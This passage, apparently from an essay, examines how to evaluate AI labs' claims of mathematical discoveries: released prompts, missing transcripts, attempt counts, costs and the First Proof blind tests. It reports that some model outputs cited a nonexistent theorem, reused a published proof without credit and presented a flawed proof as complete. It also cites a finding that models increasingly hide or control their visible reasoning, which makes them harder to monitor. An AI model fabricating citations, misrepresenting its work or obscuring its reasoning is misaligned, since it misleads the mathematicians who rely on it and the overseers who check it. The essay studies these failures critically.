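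Most of the prompt concerns how to organize the search. The model may run up to 64 agents at once. It should start with many different approaches, keep most agents unaware of which one is currently favored, and abandon a stalled approach unless an agent finds a new mechanism. Some agents should look for flaws in every candidate proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most of the prompt is "scaffolding" to make the model put in the necessary effort (*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*).

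The cycle double cover prompt contains some mathematical help. It includes an instruction to assume that a complete proof exists, so the agents didn't have to divide their time between proving the conjecture and looking for a counterexample. This hint amounts to about one bit on Gowers's measure of difficulty. The unit distance prompt had no such hint, because its instruction was to prove or disprove the conjecture. The cycle double cover prompt also lists errors specific to the problem, such as a simplification that introduces a bridge. Whoever wrote the list, whether a person or another AI, knew how earlier attempts tend to go wrong.

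It also names "flow formulations" among about ten possible approaches, and the successful proof starts from a flow. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* begins with a standard reduction to networks in which three links meet at every point. A known theorem then gives each link a label of three binary digits, not all zero, so that the three labels at each point cancel. The model replaced each label with a pair of three-digit strings so that any given string appears on either none or two of the links at a point. For instance, links labeled 001, 010 and 011 can receive the pairs {000, 001}, {001, 011} and {000, 011}. The links that carry a given string then form closed loops. Every link carries two strings, so the loops cover each link exactly twice.

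The difficulty is that each link has two ends, and the choice of pair has to be the same at both. The model proved with some linear algebra that a consistent choice is always possible. The prompt mentioned flows, but specialists had used them on such problems since the 1970s, so the mention gave the model little help. Readers can judge how much it helped only because the prompt is public.

A transcript would also settle the smaller question of why the run was shorter than the prompt required. The prompt includes an instruction to "spend at least 8 hours on this" before giving up or returning an answer, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the run took just under an hour. The model may have ignored the instruction once it had a proof, or it may have counted the combined time of up to 64 agents, which could have come to about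 60 hours.

Outsiders can at least try the prompt, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on the day of the announcement. The exact version matters because a later one may have been trained on the published proof. An agent with web access could also find the proof online. For Navier–Stokes, outsiders would also need access to the internal model.

### Methods sections, notebooks and shared code

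The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Woit proposed that mathematicians who use AI agents should describe their equipment and procedure in a methods section, as experimental scientists do. He wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, which prompts it had given the agents, and when. He first complained that such announcements came with no information about how the laboratory got the result, then added an update when a correspondent pointed him to OpenAI's description.

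Woit's readers raised two good objections. One said that nobody asks human mathematicians to document their inspiration, and that a proof a computer can check is already more reproducible than most research. Another noted that methods sections rarely contain enough detail for anyone outside the subfield to repeat an experiment. Woit replied to the first that mathematicians needed to understand the new tools well enough to use them and decide how to respond to them, and that reproducibility was not the point.

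The first objection is right about the theorem, whose validity doesn't depend on how it was produced. But OpenAI said that it released the result to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, which is a claim about the system. The run is the experiment behind that claim and the theorem is its outcome, so the details of the run should be reported, just as a referee would expect a chemist to report the reaction conditions along with a yield.

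A laboratory notebook is a closer match to a transcript. Scientists record what they did each day, including what failed. Until 2013 the United States gave patents to the first person to invent something instead of the first to file, and inventors used dated notebooks to prove they were first. The time stamps on OpenAI's prompts could similarly show when its agents first received the forced versions. An investigator can also inspect a notebook privately, so a record can be useful without being public.

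Researchers who rely on computation often share their code, data and settings so that others can rerun the analysis. The equivalent for an AI run is the prompt, the harness and the exact model. Keeping these also lets a laboratory compare systems on the same problems. Feng and colleagues gave the prompts for Aletheia's 13 Erdős successes to another Google agent built on the same underlying model, which solved 8 of the problems with about twice the computing per problem. It failed on all three prompts for the arithmetic geometry paper. The comparison suggests that Aletheia's harness contributed to its success.

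OpenAI could measure how much its staff's decisions helped in a similar way, by giving the same model the original problem statements without the Euler solution or pooled insights. Repeating the Navier–Stokes run would cost a great deal, but the cycle double cover proof took under an hour. If the model proved that conjecture again from a plain statement of it, the result would be much better evidence of autonomy than any description of the first run.

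Others want laboratories to keep such records routinely. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists "complete provenance", a full history of how each result came about, among the requirements for machines that automate science. Tian and Narayanan suggest publishing a readable paper for people along with a detailed record that machines can search.

### Reasons for withholding transcripts

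Laboratories have a commercial reason to keep transcripts private. A rival can train a model on the reasoning text and gain some of the same ability at a lower cost. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

Fear of copying is a reasonable ground for withholding thousands of pages of reasoning, but a weak one for withholding the prompts, the dates and a list of what people did, because a rival could learn much less from those. OpenAI has published full prompts for the unit distance and cycle double cover proofs, so it apparently doesn't consider prompts in general too valuable to release.

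Security is a better argument for withholding the Navier–Stokes logs. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that the model ran on heightened-security clusters without live web access, according to TNW. Logs from such a cluster could contain details of the company's tools and safeguards that would help an attacker. OpenAI could remove those details or let a few outsiders read the logs on its premises. But redacting millions of messages would be a large job, and readers would have to trust that the company had removed only what it needed to.

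Confidentiality can also protect people outside the company. Transcripts may contain private remarks by employees or unpublished ideas from collaborators. If Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts had somehow ended up in OpenAI's logs, releasing the logs would have exposed them. But the people affected can agree to disclosure, and OpenAI deserves credit for offering to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used. This would have let them see when the forced versions first appeared, but not whether the company had trained the model on their data.

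Showing the prompts only to the pair would have done little to convince anyone else, since both had a stake in the outcome. A mathematician trusted by both sides could read the prompts and report on them without publishing them. OpenAI is not alone in withholding such material. One commenter on Woit's post complained that Alpöge had released no prompts or transcripts for several of his results with Claude, including the Jacobian counterexample.

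Transcripts are also becoming less informative about the model's own reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. A future transcript might contain a prompt, a few unrevealing remarks and a correct proof. Arul Shankar tried to read the unit distance model's intuition from its chain of thought, which was already uncertain because OpenAI had abridged the text. With a transcript like that, the attempt would be hopeless. But a complete transcript would still contain every hint and correction that people typed, however little of its reasoning the model wrote down.

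## Computing cost and the number of attempts

The transcript of a successful run shows what people typed during that run, but nothing about failed runs. A laboratory that succeeds on its first attempt can publish the same proof and transcript as one that succeeds on its three hundredth, so outsiders need to know the number of attempts to tell them apart.

### How repeated tries add up

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and that the tries are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

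1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success is roughly 10% in ten tries, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. A laboratory that can afford 300 tries will very likely have a success to announce, even though its model fails 99% of the time.

In practice, repeated tries at the same problem are rarely independent. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro, a public OpenAI model, solves minor open problems 0.4% of the time in a single try. If the model has a 0.4% chance on every problem, 300 tries at any one of them have a 70% chance of producing at least one success. But if it always solves 0.4% of problems and never solves the others, 300 tries at a random problem are no better than one. Rybin thought the second explanation was mostly right, but wanted more experiments.

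After their main test on 68 open Erdős conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom gave the pre-release GPT-6 Astra more attempts on most of them, with varying budgets and settings.

| Subject of the conjecture | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that are nearly two-colorable | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| Sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 |
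| Trees inside dense networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| How many links a network can have while avoiding a pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance of success, ten straight successes on the first two conjectures would be almost impossible. The model's chances depended far more on the problem than on the number of attempts. Repetition did help on the three conjectures with mixed results, where a single attempt could easily have missed the solution.

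Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect when a laboratory tries many problems once each. If a model always solves three of 300 problems and never solves the rest, its average success rate is only 1%, but the laboratory is certain to have at least one success to announce.

What counts as an attempt can also be unclear. The roughly 10,000 agents in the group that solved Navier–Stokes did not make 10,000 independent attempts, because they exchanged ideas. The number of separate groups would be closer to the number of attempts, though OpenAI staff also passed insights between groups. The company didn't report how many groups there were.

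### The missing denominator

Tao writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks to fill in, including the expense, the amount of human supervision and the success rate. A list of solved problems isn't enough to fill in the success rate, because ten solutions are compatible with almost any rate above zero, depending on how many problems the model tried. If it had tried all 652 Erdős problems that were open when Bloom chose his 68, ten solutions would be a rate of 1.5%.

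Some projects report how many problems they attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom describe one by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection and resolved nine. Reporting the total shows that the agent resolved 2.5% of the statements, whereas nine solutions alone would look similar to OpenAI's ten. The nine statements covered only seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

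The costs in the table show how misleading a list of successes can be. If Adamczewski and Bloom had published only the cheapest successful run for each of the five conjectures, they could have announced five solutions for $1,586, or about $317 each. All their attempts together cost over $220,000, which is nearly 140 times as much and comes to more than $44,000 per solved conjecture. That total includes solving some conjectures more than once, so a more economical search would cost less. In their main test, which allowed one attempt per conjecture and $300 per attempt, they estimated an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution.

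Even successful runs vary considerably in cost. Astra's six disproofs of the conjecture about two-colorable networks cost between $47 and $271 each, so a laboratory that reports a single run could honestly give any of the six costs.

### What the $2,000 covers

OpenAI's cost figure for the ten Astra results has the same problem. The company put the total for the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" at about $2,000, using the API rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that was already on sale. API rates are the prices developers pay to use a model in their own software.

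Reporters and commentators interpreted this sentence differently. Scientific American gave $2,000 as the total token cost. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, applied the figure to "successful solution tokens". Willison (2026) read it as less than $2,000 per result, which would allow a total of nearly $20,000.

Harvey's reading fits OpenAI's wording best. OpenAI wrote "total", which counts against Willison's reading, and "the tokens needed to find a solution" most naturally means the tokens used in the run that found it. The $2,000 can't include the cost of problems that Astra failed to solve, because the sentence covers only "these problems", and OpenAI described the ten as "a selection". It probably also excludes failed runs on the same ten problems, though the wording doesn't settle this.

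The distinction can change the cost per result a hundredfold. In each of the hypothetical cases below, the model solves ten problems, and every run costs $200 whether it succeeds or fails.

| Hypothetical case | Runs | Total cost | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 problems, one run each | 10 | $2,000 | $200 |
| 10 problems, five runs each | 50 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 200 problems, one run each | 200 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
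| 200 problems, five runs each | 1,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |

The figures in the last three rows may still be too low, because failed runs tend to cost more than successful ones. In Adamczewski and Bloom's main test, Astra's two counted successes finished within budget, while nearly all its other attempts continued until the money ran out.

Even $20,000 would be a low price for settling a question that had been open for decades, so the ten results were probably good value in any of these cases. The number of failures matters more to a mathematician who wants to know how likely a $200 run is to solve a different problem. A single run seems almost certain to work in the first case, but has a 5% chance in the third and a 1% chance in the fourth.

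Astra had no public price on August 1, so OpenAI used Sol's prices, which also made the $2,000 figure smaller. Adamczewski and Bloom used Sol's prices in their test too. After OpenAI published Astra's prices, they found that their runs had cost 1.8 to 2.0 times as much as they had estimated. The same conversion would raise the cost of the ten results to about $3,600 to $4,000. The $2,000 also seems to leave out the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, since OpenAI describes both as later steps.

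Unclear accounting makes it hard to compare laboratories' costs. Willison mentions that Anthropic had spent $100,000 on tokens a few days earlier in a search for weaknesses in cryptography. That is 50 times OpenAI's figure, but the comparison means little if only one company included the cost of failed attempts.

### The bill for Navier–Stokes

OpenAI disclosed more about its Navier–Stokes work. It reported that the 88-hour effort took about 130 billion output tokens (tokens the model writes rather than reads), out of 300 billion for everything the agents attempted. The 130 billion tokens are equivalent to nearly 100 billion words and average about 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents.

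OpenAI's announcement gives no price, but two estimates appeared on the day of the release. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computation cost several million dollars. Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the gap between these estimates comes from the problems other than Navier–Stokes. At Willison's price of $50 per million tokens, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, which is compatible with Bubeck's "several million".

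Outsiders cannot work out what OpenAI spent from either number because, as Willison notes, nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run. A list price normally includes a profit margin, which would make $15 million too high, but a model larger than Astra might cost more per token. API customers also pay for the tokens a model reads, and the agents had 4.9 million messages from one another to read.

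Both estimates leave out training, which for a leading model costs far more than several million dollars. This is reasonable for estimating the cost of the next theorem, since the company was training the model anyway, but misleading for estimating what a university would need to spend to do the same from scratch. The estimates also exclude the staff's time. A few days of salaries would hardly change the total, but during those days the staff decided where to send the agents.

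Willison's $15 million total covers the whole search for a breakthrough, including failed problems, because OpenAI published the token count for the entire effort. The agents used about 170 billion tokens, or 57% of the total, on problems other than Navier–Stokes. At Willison's price, those tokens cost $8.5 million, part of which paid for the Euler result.

OpenAI also partly disclosed how many problems it attempted. It tried all six Millennium problems then open and reported solving one. Its failure to solve the other five is weak evidence that the model couldn't have solved them, because staff moved agents off them once Navier–Stokes looked promising. The company also tried "a few other high-impact problems" and some easier ones, but didn't list them all or say how many there were.

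### Success rates at different budgets

OpenAI had published better evidence of repeatability with the unit distance proof in May. After checking the first proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute (the computing a model uses while working on an answer) and plotted how often they succeeded. As Rybin reads the chart, longer reasoning led to a higher success rate.

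More laboratories should do this. The company noticed the first proof because that run succeeded, and the success could have been luck. The later runs counted whether they succeeded or not, so they are a fair measure of how often the model solves this problem.

A success rate also allows a realistic estimate of cost. If a run costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. Rybin estimated the cost of the successful run from the published summary of the model's reasoning, which is 120 pages long. If the full reasoning was 20 times longer, it would fill 2,400 pages, or at most one to two million tokens. At $50 per million tokens, which was the highest running cost Rybin knew of for any model, the run would have cost no more than $100. If half of such runs succeeded, for example, a proof would cost about $200 on average. At the much higher price OpenAI charged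 for GPT-5.5 Pro, the run would cost $540, and a proof would cost about $1,080 at the same success rate.

The factor of 20 is a guess, so these numbers are rough. They also apply to a single problem that OpenAI already knew the model could solve. The company did not publish success rates for the other Erdős problems in the same test.

Charts like OpenAI's are easy to misread. Rybin describes OpenAI's chart as showing the effect of doubling the number of reasoning tokens. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses similar charts that OpenAI published for o1, an earlier model, in which accuracy appears to climb steadily. The compute axis in those charts is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computing required by the same factor. Four doublings take up little room on the page but require 16 times the computing.

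Rybin also compared OpenAI's curve with the formula for repeated tries, and found that longer reasoning improved the success rate faster than extra attempts would. Suppose, for illustration, that a short run succeeds 2% of the time and a run 16 times as long succeeds half the time. Sixteen independent short runs would use the same number of tokens but would have only a 28% chance of succeeding at least once. The long run may do better because it can build on its partial results, while each short run has to start again. A large budget may therefore reflect one long and fairly dependable run rather than repeated attempts until one succeeded by luck.

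### Best performance and reliable performance

A discovery claim is evidence of the best a model can do, since one success is enough to make the claim. People who rely on a model also need to know how often it fails. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

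They asked each model every question six times. From the number of correct answers they calculated two probabilities for four tries drawn at random from the six: that at least one is correct (pass@4), and that all four are correct (pass^4). If c of the six answers are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the formulas are

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4).

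A model that gets five out of six attempts right scores 100% on the first measure, because any four attempts must include a correct one. It scores 33% on the second, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts are all correct. A model that gets three of the six right still scores 100% on the first measure but scores 0% on the second.

The test has 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, and the same five models averaged 85.8%. This stricter standard also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind under the stricter standard.

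These results again show that tries are not independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time because its errors fell mostly on the same few questions. Different models often failed on the same questions too. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, although it followed the same logic as the other three. Switching to another model may therefore help less than an independent try would.

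The scores probably understate the models' reliability on easy questions in general, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong during development. People are not perfectly consistent either. The human testers, who answered each question only once, got 90.8% of the original questions in the final set right.

The more generous measure is often the right one for mathematical discovery. When Lean can reject every incorrect proof, a laboratory needs only one correct proof, and the failed attempts waste only computing time. A hospital or engineering firm that uses the same model without such a checker bears the consequences of its wrong answers. A model that proves a famous conjecture once in 300 attempts is valuable to mathematicians, but that success is no reason to trust its other 299 answers.

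### Counting failures in medicine and physics

Medical researchers have long worried about publication bias, the tendency for successes to reach print more often than failures. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published results of antidepressant trials with the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 trials. Judging by the published papers, 94% of the trials had positive results, but the agency's own analysis found positive results in only 51%. Most of the negative trials were either unpublished or published in a form that made them look positive. Tao sees similar "severe reporting bias" in the public evidence about AI and mathematics.

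Medicine's main remedy is registration. Before enrolling the first patient, researchers describe a trial and the main outcome it will measure in a public registry. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that weren't registered this way. Anyone can look for registered trials whose results were never reported. *FrontierMath Erdős* has much the same design, because Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in advance and the paper reports the outcome for every one. OpenAI must also have known which Erdős problems it was giving its model in May, so it could have published the list with the failures marked.

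Particle physicists must correct for the number of places they search. If random noise has a probability p of producing a convincing signal in any one place, the chance of at least one false signal in k independent places is again 1 − (1 − p)^k. In 2015, the ATLAS experiment at CERN recorded an excess of photon pairs that suggested a new particle. Noise would produce such a large excess at that mass only about once in 20,000 experiments. After allowing for all the other masses and widths they had searched, the physicists estimated that the chance of noise producing such an excess anywhere was about one in 50. The excess disappeared when they collected more data in 2016.

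Unreported trials or searches make claims about a new drug or particle less believable, but an AI model's failed attempts do not make a Lean-checked proof any less certain. A laboratory that tried a million times before it proved a theorem has still proved it, but any inference from the theorem to the model's ability needs to be corrected for the number of attempts.

When the checker can make mistakes, the number of attempts affects how confident readers should be in the result. Suppose a referee or an AI grader wrongly accepts 1% of faulty proofs. If a model produces 300 faulty proofs and the checker's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is about 95%. A laboratory that relies on such a checker needs to report its failed attempts so that others can judge whether the result is correct and how capable the model is.

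## Tests designed and run by outsiders

AI laboratories decide which of their successes to announce, and they rarely list their failures. In a project called First Proof, university mathematicians choose the problems instead, keep the answers secret until the test is over, and report every result. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) describes the project as an attempt to regain control of a story that technology companies had been telling. First Proof has tested AI on three batches of ten problems, in February, June and October 2026.

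### An open trial in February

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten questions that had come up in their research. They had answered each with a proof of roughly five pages or less but had never published the answers or presented them in talks, so a model was very unlikely to have seen a solution in training or to find one online. Most of the questions were lemmas, the intermediate steps of longer papers, and many were too minor to publish separately.

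The group posted encrypted answers and released them about a week later. In the meantime, anyone could try the problems with any AI system and as much human help as they liked. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems.

Nobody formally graded the results. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, told Johnson that AI had solved between six and eight problems. Daniel Litt put the number at "maybe eight" in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, and said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The organizers had asked participants for complete transcripts but couldn't require them, so it was often unclear how much of a solution came from the people running the model.

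### How the June test worked

For the second batch, the organizers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Mathematicians from outside the organizing team contributed ten problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The contributors promised not to work for AI companies between March and September, and wrote a statement in advance explaining how new their argument was and how hard the problem had been.

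The organizers first gave the candidate problems to several public models for up to 30 minutes each, through a service that kept no record of the problems. In the February trials, OpenAI could retain the questions for 30 days. The organizers discarded two candidates whose answers followed quickly from the literature, and the models solved none of the remaining ten. This screening made the batch harder for AI than a random sample of lemmas, though the limit on proof length excluded most problems that mathematicians consider really hard.

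Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a public OpenAI model, which received each problem with a short prompt. The other three were harnesses that academic teams had built around public models. The organizers started each harness on a fresh cloud computer, gave it all ten problems at once, and allowed it 24 hours with no human interaction. They published the code and the logs. Comparing the two batches, they call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed" in June and "not verified" in February. The June guarantee was incomplete because the models still ran on the companies' servers.

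The systems returned 39 solutions. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three of 30 expert referees. The referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject, and the top two grades counted as a pass. A solution with a mathematical error could still get "minor revisions" if the referee was confident that an expert could fix the error without anyone needing to check the correction. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

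### Seven problems out of ten

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. No single system scored 70%, though news reports could easily present the result that way.

| System | Base model | Passing solutions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | Mainly GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
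| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | about $1,014 |

The pooled result is like the mark of a student who submits four answers to each question and gets credit for the best. In this test, it took 30 mathematicians to identify the best answers. Only 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) passed.

ProofCouncil submitted nothing on the sixth problem because of errors on OpenAI's servers. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it would plausibly have solved the problem, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on all the others. This probably explains why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited the best model with "six or seven". Momus also had technical trouble, so its score may understate what the system can do.

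ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness, passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at 41 times the cost. The extra spending did bring some benefit, including a proof that a randomly disturbed curve with an extra push at height zero cannot have more than one stable long-run pattern of behavior. The proof took a different route from the human one and gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

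The authors' advance statements suggest that human effort is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is for AI. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on the work behind their problem, and two systems solved it essentially without flaws. Larry Guth spent about two weeks, at a third of his working time, on a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no system made substantial progress on it. A laboratory's claim that its model solved "a problem that took experts months" may therefore be accurate but weak evidence of the model's ability.

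### Hard steps and missing credit

The referees repeatedly found that AI solutions covered routine steps in detail and rushed through the hardest ones. On a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, the authors had predicted that AI would have the most trouble verifying its construction. No system passed. ChatGPT explained the easy material clearly but offered only a vague paragraph about standard arguments for the crucial step. ProofCouncil cited the fact needed for that step as if it were in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but nobody had proved it, and they expected a proof to take substantial work.

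ChatGPT's attempt at Guth's problem was worse. It cited one of Guth's own papers for a theorem that the paper does not contain. The theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, so it easily deduced the answer.

Such errors take a lot of work to find. ChatGPT also submitted a supposedly complete proof for the problem about the random process, but it contained a mistake that the organizers said would be hard for a nonexpert to isolate. OpenAI's prompt may have contributed by telling the model not to return until it had a complete proof. Other systems were clearer about what they hadn't proved. On Guth's problem, ProofCouncil made it very clear that its result was only partial.

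The clearest case of uncredited borrowing involved a problem by Richard Schwartz of Brown University. In 2025 he published a proof about how short a paper strip can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. His new problem was to find the same limit under different rules for bending and stretching. He wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

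Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published argument. ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of his paper line by line and kept its terminology and labels, but did not cite it. The UCLA harness cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. One referee, presumably Schwartz, wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not" cited.

All three solutions passed. The organizers had told referees not to rate a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad the citations. This is sensible for measuring mathematical ability, but it means a passing solution is not necessarily publishable. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately if a person had submitted it.

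### The October results

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and introduced a penalty for wrong answers. Referees scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and a system could decline a problem for a score of zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a worthless one earns −1, a system with probability p of being right has an expected score from submitting of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. A system that can judge its own work should therefore decline the problem when its proof is more likely wrong than right.

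First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems that took part. The numbers of correct solutions come from First Proof's October 14, 2026, announcement of the results and from the full scores restated in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

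| System | Main base model | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10, with 5 declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

Counting only correct solutions hides the effect of the penalty. Siege got three of its five submissions right, while MerLean apparently submitted all ten and got four right. Many users would prefer Siege's record, since they would have two wrong proofs to catch instead of six.

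The harnesses again had very different effects. ProofCouncil, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved two more problems than Astra did by itself, but it cost $1,888 compared with $36, or over $900 for each additional problem. MerLean also used Astra and solved three fewer. A laboratory that reports a result from "our model" without describing the harness omits something that can evidently make the result much better or worse.

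Humanize was the first entrant with an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. It spent about $2,000, and all of its submissions contained major errors. That is discouraging for mathematicians who want to rerun such tests without depending on a company's servers.

First Proof wrote that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June, apparently counting the problem ProofCouncil missed because of the server errors as solved. Ten problems are too few to measure such an improvement well. A system that solves half of all such problems would get seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time by luck. The October problems may also have been easier or harder for AI than those in June. The fall in OpenAI's cost from $117 to $36 is better evidence of progress.

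Citation improved but remained weak. Referees considered the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

### Blind tests in other sciences

Biologists have run a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) since 1994 to test methods of predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and determining that shape in a laboratory can take years. The organizers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined or will soon determine, but have not published. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences and send back predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing which team made each one.

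The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, about the size of an atom.) In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which the organizers regarded as close to experimental accuracy. One of the proteins came from a German group that had tried for about ten years to determine its structure without success, so no one could have leaked the answer. With AlphaFold's prediction, the group determined the structure in half an hour.

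Biologists accepted AlphaFold's accuracy largely because of CASP, although DeepMind did not release the program until the following year. First Proof could not do the same for an unreleased mathematical model, because since June its organizers have accepted only public models or harnesses that use them. They want full transparency, and they want to inform mathematicians about tools they can use themselves. They therefore could not test the internal models that disproved the unit distance conjecture in May or solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. This is the project's most important limitation, because outsiders have the most trouble checking claims about internal models.

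CASP could test an unreleased program because DeepMind ran it and sent in only the predictions. First Proof could offer laboratories the same arrangement, with secret problems and a deadline. This would show whether a laboratory could solve the problems, but not whether its model did so alone. OpenAI, for example, employs several mathematicians who could help. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a CASP category that allowed human intervention, so the contest likewise established that the predictions were accurate, but not that the program made them without help. To verify both the results and the model's autonomy, outsiders would have to supervise the run inside the laboratory, as embedded assessors might.

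Grading is also much easier in CASP, where a computer can measure the distance between a prediction and the experimental result. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist who helped write the February questions, told Johnson that it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself" that an AI's proof is right. Requiring Lean proofs would save much of that work, but would exclude fields whose definitions nobody has formalized yet.

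*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) similarly tested AI agents on two unpublished AI research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the questions' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge other approaches to their own questions harshly. Still, the outcome is a reason not to assume that success in mathematics carries over to research where the agent has to decide what counts as a convincing answer.

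### Money from AI companies

First Proof had no funding for its first batch. Formal grading costs money, and First Proof has since accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as funds from Google.org, the US defense research agency DARPA, and foundations. Anthropic and OpenAI both had systems in the October test, so they helped fund an evaluation of their own systems.

First Proof has several safeguards against influence from the companies that donate to it. Their donations cover the creation of problems and the assessment of solutions, including modest research funding for referees, but do not pay the editorial board or the directors. The foundation publishes its expenses. Most importantly, referees don't know whose solution they are grading, and anyone can read their reports alongside the solutions. The results also show no obvious favoritism, since Anthropic's system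 finished fourth of five by number of correct solutions.

The arrangement compares well with FrontierMath, an earlier set of several hundred problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems and solutions. First Proof depends on companies in a subtler way, because it needs their money and cooperation for each new batch. This could make its organizers reluctant to adopt rules the companies dislike, though I have seen no evidence that this has happened.

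### Why laboratory claims look more impressive

First Proof supports the laboratories' basic claim that AI can prove new research-level statements without human help. It also supports their claims about cost, since GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. The August announcement of ten results from an internal version of Astra is more believable now that outsiders have tested the released model. But the referees found, as mathematicians had said of those ten results, that models are strongest where existing work provides a close template and that they often fail to credit that work.

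Part of the remaining difference comes from selective reporting. ChatGPT's five passing solutions in June cost a total of $57. If OpenAI had run the same test privately, it could have announced five new research-level proofs at that price and not mentioned the five failures, including the invented theorem.

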